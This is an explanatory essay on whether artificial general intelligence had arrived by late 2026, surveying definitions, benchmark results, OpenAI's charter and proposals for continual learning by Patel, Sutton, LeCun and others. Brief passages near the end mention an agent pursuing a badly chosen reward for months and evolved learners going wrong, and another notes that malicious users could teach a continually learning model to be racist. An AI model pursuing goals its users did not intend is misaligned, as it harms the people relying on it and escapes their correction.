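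Huang did not define AGI in September, but he had done so in the spring, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it already existed. He defined it as an AI agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%, R&D World reported.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a good reason to check the claim, but not to think it false. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic. He told another podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

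### The argument in *Nature*

In early 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a *Nature* comment called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four academics' fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They start from a common informal definition, that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Then they ask how much we demand of people before we credit them with general intelligence.

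They argue that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. On their view, it doesn't require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of everything, since no human has it. A surgeon who speaks one language and can't play chess is still generally intelligent. A machine also shouldn't have to think the way a brain does, and it shouldn't have to surpass humans, since surpassing them would be superintelligence.

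Chen and colleagues then weigh the evidence as we do with other people, whose minds we can't observe directly either. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is roughly that of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in a written conversation. In March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best models had reached the first two levels, and that this is already more evidence than we ask for before calling a stranger intelligent.

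Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as accepting that current models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted, as humans do". But they say intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. They say it doesn't require efficient learning either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year.

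The oracle comparison is fairly persuasive, because most people would call something intelligent if it answered every question correctly, even if it never asked one. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects that forming new goals in unfamiliar situations may be part of general intelligence, and that the oracle comparison merely assumes otherwise. His objection has some merit, because deciding which problem deserves a year's work seems to be a cognitive task that humans do, and the comment's own definition of general intelligence covers almost all such tasks.

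The chess comparison is weaker. It shows that slow learning in the past doesn't reduce present skill, but critics who ask for continual learning are worried about what a system can learn in the future. A chess master who could never learn anything again would still play like a master but couldn't be trained for any other job. If learning a job over several months counts as a cognitive task, then the definition seems to require lasting learning after all.

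The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, rejects judging intelligence by behaviour. His example is a gigantic table that lists every possible conversation with a sensible reply to each. It would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin is right that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he accepts that such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real model can be one, and the example doesn't show what real models do instead.

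Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that success on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, is poor evidence of flexibility because developers can train for the tests. In one study they cite, models rating the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts as people, but answered confidently when the evidence was thin or mixed and people tended to hold back. They add that models lack persistent goals and rely on humans to set up tasks and correct the results. They also dismiss the mathematical successes of the time, a few solved problems from a list left by Paul Erdős, as quick recombinations of known techniques.

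### What the models did later in 2026

The point about mathematics soon looked dated. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. In the same month OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that a stronger, unreleased model had generated it. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) fairly points out of this episode that one system's discovery doesn't prove what another can do.

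Astra's results in office work were good but far from complete. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. It scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires automating a workflow with several steps. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, which reports the office scores, such tasks are relevant to AGI because the model has to maintain a goal through many decisions and corrections.

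Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is an odd objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, since most people would consider a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do to be at human level.

### Things that nearly everyone can do

Chen and colleagues argue convincingly that general intelligence doesn't require matching the best expert in every field, because no human does. That argument doesn't work against critics who point to things almost every human can do. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

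In early 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* listed things that AI models still did badly. They were worse than almost all humans at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They often failed at simple web navigation, fell for scams when they ran a vending machine, and couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week. Todd concluded that the models were impressively general but did not meet any of four prominent definitions of AGI. Parts of the list were soon out of date, and by September web navigation would have been a poor example. The items about long projects and learning from experience have stayed more accurate.

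The psychometric score from the Center for AI Safety is a more systematic way to look for gaps like these. *Psychometric* means based on the measurement of people's mental abilities. Psychologists have long defined "general intelligence" through such measurement. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the general factor is whatever the tests have in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that most of the debate about AGI has made no reference to this work. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They took their ten abilities, worth ten points each, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

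ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?* ("GPT-5 is a genius with amnesia" in the first part of the headline) gives most of the separate scores. The combined scores for the last three abilities can be calculated from the totals.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
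| Understanding images | 0 | 4 |
| Understanding sound | 0 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory, memory retrieval and speed (30 points in all) | 9 | 11 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for storing memories stayed at zero. The website for the score lists no model later than GPT-5, so there is no official figure for Astra. Todd guessed in early 2026 that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100 on everything. Astra would presumably do better still.

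The total is not a very good guide to how close a system is to AGI. Because it is a simple sum, a system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 and seem nearly finished, even though it would forget each day's work when the day ended. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would reflect that dependence, and would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

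The zero depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its harness. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching through old records as covering up the lack of a real memory. If that rules out notes, any model with fixed weights must score close to zero on storage, however useful it is in practice. If the harness may keep notes, as Brockman would allow, a current system would get at least some of the ten points, depending on how well it uses its notes after several months of work.

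### Tests from before Astra

The AGI Society, a group of researchers that runs a yearly AGI conference, responded to Brockman and Huang within a week. It pointed out that neither had named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It then assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include the Turing test; Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do; and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.

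Many of the proposals had no result from Astra itself, so the society distinguished among direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found no comparable test. For the Turing test, for example, it had to rely on earlier GPT models. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports the society's conclusion that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI, and rightly adds that an untested ability is different from a missing one. The comparison gives more reason to doubt Brockman's and Huang's confidence than to doubt Astra's abilities.

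One of the proposals came from a bet made at the end of 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Seven are things that capable people do: follow a new film and explain its characters' motives, do the same for a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs with no made-up cases, write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a layperson's description, and translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The other three are to produce, with little or no human help, books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel.

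According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may be right if success requires reliability across every film, game or proof. But Astra had translated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer can check and had done very well on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, so at least two of the tasks no longer look far off.

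The pass mark of eight tasks out of ten is harder to defend as a standard for human-level intelligence, because almost no human would reach it. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so an AI that did all the others would still need one prize-winning achievement to pass. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and Chen and colleagues' argument about individual humans strongly supports this objection. Failing all seven of the other tasks would damage a claim of AGI much more than failing the three that require prize-winning work.

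Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to this view by pointing to the limits of robots. He has often said in talks that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without practising first, and he asks where the robot is that can do the same. Chen and colleagues reply to such objections that intelligence doesn't need a body, and they give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice.

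LeCun's objection is about understanding and learning, so it isn't answered by the example of Hawking, which shows only that intelligence doesn't depend on physical ability. Hawking couldn't load a dishwasher, but he could have told someone else how to do it and seen which plate was about to fall. Whether a model can do that in any kitchen is a fair question about its mind, and GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for images suggests that models couldn't in 2025. Self-driving cars don't settle the matter for Astra either, since they run on other systems, and people had collections of single-purpose machines before anyone talked about AGI.

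### OpenAI's definition, applied to OpenAI

To meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, AI would have to work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. OpenAI's own research department is a favorable setting for testing AI against that standard, because researchers there work on computers, can easily check much of their work, and have the newest models and every reason to use them.

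OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published three days after Astra, described an automated AI researcher as something the company still aimed to build. OpenAI said it had a research "intern", which it defined as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in Gear Live, 2026). By mid-August, its agents were putting in about three working days of effort for every eight hours a human worked. But humans had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue, as Fortune (2026) reported.

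This falls short of the charter's definition in several ways. Agents that need help with most of the longer tasks they complete are not highly autonomous. Well-defined tasks probably suit an agent better than the rest of a researcher's job does. An agent can also finish a task without outperforming the person who would otherwise have done it. Finally, AI research is a tiny part of the economy, which includes a great deal of nursing, cooking, driving and building, and the charter makes no exception for manual work.

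How much an unreliable agent is worth depends a lot on whether someone checks its work. Suppose an agent finishes half of its tasks without help, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. It would then complete a project of four such tasks without help only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). But if a researcher can easily recognise a good result and lets the agent try each task three times, it will succeed at least once on about 88% of tasks. In reality, an agent that fails a hard task once will often fail it again, so the second figure is too hopeful. The difference between the figures still helps explain how the same agents can be extremely valuable to OpenAI's researchers and a long way from replacing them.

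So by OpenAI's best-known definition AGI had not arrived with Astra, even inside OpenAI. If its agents stopped needing help with short research tasks, long projects, other occupations and physical work would still be left. (Brockman himself seems to prefer a looser wording that OpenAI has also used, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is so vague that it's hard to say what would count against it.)

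### What is left when the words are fixed

Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived comes from differing definitions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said as early as 2023 that it had, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. Forrester's analysts used a slightly higher standard, a system that works within a specific field under close supervision, and found that Astra only just meets it.

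| What one requires of AGI | Whose standard | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing many things without direct training for each | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, and years ago |
| Breadth and depth like an individual human's, with goals, a body and fast learning left out | Chen and colleagues | Yes, on a reasonable reading |
| Learning, collaborating and building tools under close supervision | Forrester | Just about |
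| The level of a well-educated adult on all ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | No in 2025, and nobody has published a later score |
| Eight of ten tasks, including at least one worthy of a major prize | Marcus and Brundage | No |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | No |

Someone could accept every row of this table without contradiction. The disagreement about goals is similar, at least for now. Chen and colleagues agree with their critics that current models don't set independent goals, but they differ on whether the word "intelligence" applies to a system that doesn't set its own goals.

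The disagreement about learning is only partly about what counts as general intelligence. If Astra were given the job in the furniture maker's accounts office for six months, Chen and colleagues could predict that it would keep forgetting which customers pay late, and still call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues could make the same prediction and conclude that it isn't, and no experiment would settle that disagreement. But Brockman thinks notes in a scratchpad may be all the memory a system needs, while Forrester's analysts, who also believe AGI is here, write that what Astra learns "dies with the run". Those two views lead to different expectations about how the accounts would look in month six.

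## The view that learning from experience is still missing

Many researchers doubt that notes will ever be an adequate memory. They think a system isn't general until it keeps improving from its own experience, as the new employee in the accounts office does. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a model learns "essentially nothing" once developers release it. The company's engineers do most of the learning, because they have to build the next version.

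*Continual Learning*, an essay on the AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues, explains that saved records might not fix this because storing an experience is different from learning from it. A system with good records can look up which customers paid late last year, while a system that has learned from those cases also gets better at spotting a late payer it has never dealt with. The distinction is useful but not sharp, because a good model could read its own records, work out what late payers have in common and write that down too. Whether records are enough therefore depends largely on how much of what a person learns in a job can be put into writing.

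People who think this gap exists disagree about how to close it. Some expect developers to add lasting learning to today's language models. Others want to build a different kind of learner.

### Teaching the saxophone with written notes

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, came to the problem after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these tasks, which he thought impressive. But he was frustrated that they stayed at 5 however much feedback he gave, whereas his human editors had become extremely good.

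Patel asks us to imagine teaching the saxophone this way. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. He fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for a third student. Patel says no student would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became, yet users have no other way to teach a model.

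The example is a little unfair. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that words convey badly, but much office work consists of words, and a new clerk can learn a lot from a predecessor's handover notes. A language model is also less like a beginner than like a professional clarinettist who has never held a saxophone, and a page of notes might be quite helpful to her.

Patel's other examples are harder to dismiss because they involve only text. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions for about the first four paragraphs are bad. They become good after he rewrites those paragraphs, but when the session ends, the model loses what it picked up about his style. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises a long session to save space. Patel found that it would often then undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the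 change.

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model further on a particular job. Patel doubts this will be enough, since nobody had to build a practice environment for every part of his editors' work. They learned by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He can imagine a model that takes a vague complaint and invents its own exercises, but he thinks this would be very hard to build.

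In a reply under the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that people on the job may be doing something much like reinforcement learning when they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. On his account, models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and models were improving at both. Greenblatt also suspects that some ordinary extra training would have fixed most of Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had bothered to turn this into an easy product.

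That seems right about the podcast. The answer is weaker for a job where nobody can say in advance what counts as doing well. The model has to work out the standard from a few complaints, and Greenblatt says that judging its own work is one of the two things it is bad at.

Patel thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment. But he expected much more of AI in the long run, once models can learn on the job. Copies working in thousands of offices could then pool what they learn, so that in effect one AI would be learning every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further improvement in its algorithms.

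In August 2026 Patel was still using the saxophone example, and still thought that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if all it carried from one session to the next was a file of notes. He was also writing about what would happen once companies solved this problem. He points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from use, a model held back for those four months would miss what it could have learned from public use, and companies would feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner.

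### What the laboratories forecast

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning, meaning improvement over a long run of experience without losing what came before, was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports this remark and a bolder one from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, who predicted that someone would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" in 2026. These are the main dated forecasts from that period, including one from a co-author of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, who replied to Patel's essay:

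| Who | What they expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken | An agent that does your taxes, including chasing the invoices | By the end of 2026 |
| Patel | The same for a small business, as well as a competent manager could do it in a week | Even odds by 2028 |
| Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| The *AI 2027* co-author | Flexible learning during use | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
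| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |

The *AI 2027* co-author gives an earlier date than Patel mostly because he expects AI to speed up AI research. An advance that would otherwise arrive in 2032 would then arrive soon after AI could do the programming.

Amodei's position has shifted. In a February 2026 interview he said he was sceptical that continual learning was needed at all, though he added that nobody knew yet. He also suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe. This suggestion has some merit, since a company can test a model with fixed weights and know that users will get the same model. If a model learned from every conversation, Transformer notes, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. But the claim that continual learning is unnecessary is harder to check by a given date than the claim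 that it is easier than it looks.

Outside the big laboratories, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI had already gone further. He thinks that if companies simply keep scaling their systems, they will get something that looks just like human learning "for free". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes the more modest point that models could transform the economy without learning this way. Patel disputes how large that transformation would be, but even if Mowshowitz is right, the models might still not be general.

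Douglas does not seem to have said publicly whether he thinks his forecast has come true. With less than a month of 2026 left, it would count as true only on a generous reading of "satisfying". Continual learning does exist in narrow forms. Khurram Javed, a researcher who wants to replace today's models, accepts in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the coding company Cursor practises it, because Cursor updates the weights of its autocomplete model using data from its users. But he objects that the update pools the habits of thousands of people. A user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with all the others instead of teaching her own copy.

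### An era of experience

Javed's business partner is Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton thinks "continual learning" is a silly phrase, because until recently nobody would have imagined any other kind of learning. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough in using language, and he thinks using language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence.

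In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a system which imitates people will mostly stop at what people know. They want systems that instead learn by acting and seeing what happens, because such systems can produce their own data, and the data get better as the systems do. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

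Silver and Sutton propose that an agent have one long stream of experience, perhaps lasting years, instead of the short, separate conversations that today's chatbots mostly have. It would act through computers and instruments as well as through talk, and plan with a model of how the world responds to its actions. Its rewards would come from the results of its actions rather than from a person's opinion of its plan.

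When an assistant suggests a cake recipe, under the usual method an expert reads the recipe and scores it, so the assistant can never discover a good cake whose recipe the expert would have scored poorly. Silver and Sutton would instead have someone bake the cake, eat it and report whether it tasted good. They call this a grounded reward, and it still relies on human judgment, though the person judges after eating the cake.

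An agent that tries to maximise measurements sounds difficult to steer. One proposed solution is a second network that turns a user's wishes into a reward. If a user asks for help with learning Spanish, that network might base the reward on her exam results. If she later says she is unhappy because she passes exams but can't order dinner, it adjusts the reward. The user therefore sets the final goal, within limits set by the designers, and the agent works out how to reach it. How well this works depends on whether the user notices a poorly chosen reward before the agent has spent months pursuing it.

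Silver and Sutton thought that imitation alone was unlikely to produce superhuman ability in subjects like mathematics, and that human data could not capture new theorems. OpenAI's language models have since produced new mathematics, so starting from human text clearly did not prevent it. But developers also train these models heavily with reinforcement learning, which is a good part of what Silver and Sutton recommended. The new mathematics is therefore evidence against Sutton's claim that language models are a dead end, but it also supports reinforcement learning, the method he has spent his career on.

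Their paper also sets a looser standard for memory than Sutton did in an interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm. A footnote allows an agent to adapt by any means, including in context with fixed weights. When the interviewers suggested that chatbots already learn about their users, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

### How Sutton's agent would set itself problems

Sutton's own design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, the agent begins with no knowledge of any particular world, learns only by acting and observing, and has one purpose, which is to maximise a single number called the reward. In the standard notation of reinforcement learning, it tries to make this sum as large as possible on average:

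r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, while γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Most of the design is about how to get good at this in a world too large to learn in full. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives Sutton's summary of the cycle, whose five steps repeat for as long as the agent runs. The agent could be, for example, a kitchen robot whose reward is clean dishes in the cupboard.

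1. The robot creates a *feature*, something about its situation that it can detect. Out of simpler signals it might build "the dishwasher door is open".
2. It sets itself a *subproblem*, which is to make that feature true.
3. By practising, it learns an *option*, a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here it pulls the handle until the door is fully down. McGill University (2024) gives an even simpler example in its course notes, a robot that drives forward until it gets too close to something.
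4. It learns a *model* of the option, a prediction of what follows from it. Pulling the handle takes about five seconds and nearly always leaves the door open, unless a chair is in the way.
5. It *plans* with these predictions, stringing options together in its head before it moves.

The new options help the agent build more abstract features, such as "the kitchen is ready for guests", and the cycle starts again from those features.

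Learning options first could shorten a robot's search. Suppose a job takes twelve movements in the right order, with four movements to choose from each time. A robot that tries whole sequences blindly faces 4¹² of them, or nearly 17 million. If it first learns ten options of four movements each, finding each one takes at most 4⁴ = 256 tries, so all ten take at most 2,560. If the job consists of three of those options, there are only 10³ = 1,000 ways to arrange them, which brings the total to at most about 3,600 tries. This works only if the three useful options are among the ten, so the robot needs a good way to decide which features to practice.

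In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton named continual learning and the creation of new features from old ones as open problems (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Ordinary networks may forget old skills or gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. Sutton believes that forgetting can be cured, partly by giving each weight its own learning rate. But he said of reliable continual learning, "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he had no large demonstration of his OaK architecture.

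At the same lecture he played a video of a baby going from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again. People set themselves problems all the time, he said, such as learning to ride a bicycle. This is the most self-directed behaviour in any of these proposals. In OaK, the agent invents its own subgoals and exercises, but they all serve a reward it doesn't choose. Someone watching the kitchen robot open and close the dishwasher all afternoon might think it had chosen its own goal, but whoever builds the robot decides that clean dishes are what counts, and the robot can't decide to pursue something else instead.

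### Whether trial and error is enough

The usual objection to reinforcement learning is that it needs far too many attempts. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that it works very well in games because a computer can play millions at once and losing does no harm. In a real car, each attempt takes time and a bad one can kill you. They also liken reinforcement learning to the cherry on the cake of intelligence, because rewards give the learner so little information. Predicting the missing part of a video may provide millions of bits, and a human label between ten and ten thousand, while a reward provides a few bits, and only some of the time.

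Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, adds that basic reinforcement learning ties everything a robot learns to one task. If the reward changes from clean dishes to folded laundry, the robot has to start again. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, avoids this because a wet plate slips the same way whatever the task.

These are good objections to blind trial and error, and OaK includes a learned model and planning to address them. Sutton also insists he has nothing against prior knowledge. Javed says developers can do as much pretraining as they like, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones.

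Sutton and Javed do object to having people build the practice worlds. The interviewers pressed them on self-driving cars, which companies have trained successfully in simulators. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and correct it each time it turned out to differ from the road. He wants agents to learn and correct their own simulators. He has a fair point about the engineering work, although a company with enough engineers may not mind it, and software increasingly does some of it.

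In the same conversation, Sutton overstated his case when he said that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. Dupoux and colleagues cite one such system, MuZero, built by Silver and others, which learned its own model of Go and video games and planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that also discover their own abstractions, which is much easier to defend.

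### LeCun's machine with built-in discomfort

LeCun agrees with Sutton that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and in a talk at Brown University (2026) he called the idea that they will "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars to pursue an alternative in which the machine learns mostly by watching.

His best-known argument compares quantities of data. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he says that the public text on the internet comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, and that about as much data reaches a child's visual cortex in the first four years. Assuming twelve waking hours a day, the child receives around 1.6 million bytes per second. So children need at least as much data as language models do, but they get it from the world rather than from text.

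The comparison can't show that text is insufficient. One second of a child's view of the living room is almost identical to the next, while a page of text may contain something that took its writer years to find out. Children born blind miss nearly all those bytes and still grow up to be intelligent, although they learn about the world by touch and hearing. Models like Astra also now work with images as well as text. LeCun's argument is more convincing for robots, since few people have written down physical details such as how a wet plate behaves.

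Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes LeCun's six-part design. In a car on a snowy road, for example, the *perception* module estimates the present situation, including a bend ahead, a white surface and the car's speed. The *actor* proposes a series of actions, such as braking hard in the bend. The *world model* predicts what would follow, such as a skid. The *cost* module turns that prediction into a number for how uncomfortable the machine would be. *Short-term memory* keeps track of the situations and their costs, and the *configurator* adjusts all the other parts to the task of driving.

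The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The designers fix the intrinsic cost, which covers such things as damage, wasted energy and forbidden behaviour, and training cannot change it. The critic learns to predict how much intrinsic cost lies ahead. Suppose braking hard has a cost of 0 now, but the critic predicts a cost of 8 from the skid. Slowing early has a cost of 1 now for lost time, and the critic predicts no further cost. The machine slows early because that gives a total cost of 1 instead of 8.

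In reinforcement learning, an agent usually has to act to find out what reward it will get. LeCun's machine can simulate an action and calculate how undesirable the result would be. Because every part of the machine is a smooth mathematical function, it can also calculate how braking slightly more gently, for example, would change this, and improve the plan accordingly before acting. It plans long tasks at several levels. A cook making crêpes first decides to mix the batter, and this becomes a subgoal for the level below, which works out the hand movements.

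The world model compresses what it sees into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, leaving out details that don't matter. A driver, for example, needs to know what the other cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the trees. There is some evidence that this works. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a model of this type from Meta, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The successes so far involve fairly short, specific tasks. The same article reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling language models is about to stop working, so language models may reach AGI, by some definition, before the alternatives are ready.

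In his 2022 proposal, quoted by Wollowski (2024) in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun wrote that he wanted machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" rather than external rewards. "Intrinsic" here means that the objectives are inside the machine, but engineers still choose them by writing the intrinsic cost. The machine cannot change that cost, just as a person cannot decide to stop feeling hunger. Dawid and LeCun say that culture and other people can influence the critic, so the machine could learn new expectations about what will lead to discomfort, but it could not change what counts as discomfort. Nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably make the machine kind to people.

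### Two ways of watching a baby

LeCun and Sutton both appeal to babies, but they emphasise different ways of learning. LeCun says babies spend months mostly looking, and learn from this that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall. Sutton points to a baby experimenting with string. Dupoux and colleagues, including LeCun, think both are right. At six months, infants can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, and by nine months they have specialised in human faces, simply from what they see around them. But they learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling over, and watching adults hardly helps.

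Their 2026 proposal therefore combines System A, which learns by observing, with System B, which learns by acting. A controller called System M decides when to use each and what to pay attention to. It would also pick the data and the order of training, as engineers do now.

Dupoux and colleagues would also imitate evolution, which gave babies their version of System M. A computer would simulate whole lifetimes of learning, score each one at the end, and adjust the starting design to produce better scores. The researchers write the scoring rule by hand, so people still decide what ultimately counts, though indirectly. An evolved creature may pursue something other than what it evolved for. Animals evolved to reproduce, but they play, explore and sometimes become addicted to things that harm them, and the paper warns that machines built this way could go wrong similarly. The method would also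 require an enormous amount of computation, because each simulated lifetime provides only one score and millions might be needed. The three researchers think that fully autonomous learners are "probably decades away".

### How much a learner gets from each experience

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, accepts Patel's point about continual learning but sees a more basic problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. A model that updated its weights every night might still be a poor employee if it needed five hundred late invoices to learn what a clerk learns from three.

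LeCun illustrates the gap with a teenager learning to drive. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, Transformer notes, while the software in Waymo's driverless taxis has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the learner has driven 1,500 miles, so Waymo's software has had over 130,000 times as much practice. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the learner already has sixteen years of experience seeing and moving, and Waymo's cars drive most of those miles to carry passengers, not because the software needs them all. But even a thousandth of that ratio would be large.

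Robots provide clearer evidence. Patel observes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that a person with very little practice can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. The arms and cameras are evidently good enough, but the robots can't learn the job as quickly as the person controlling them, so companies go into a thousand homes to record people folding laundry.

Greenblatt thinks companies may get around this problem without fixing it, by using far more data and computing power than any person has and by giving every copy of a model what one copy has learned. He expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best humans. He also warns that a machine learning as much as people do from each arithmetic operation would be vastly superhuman almost at once. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected companies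 to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many.

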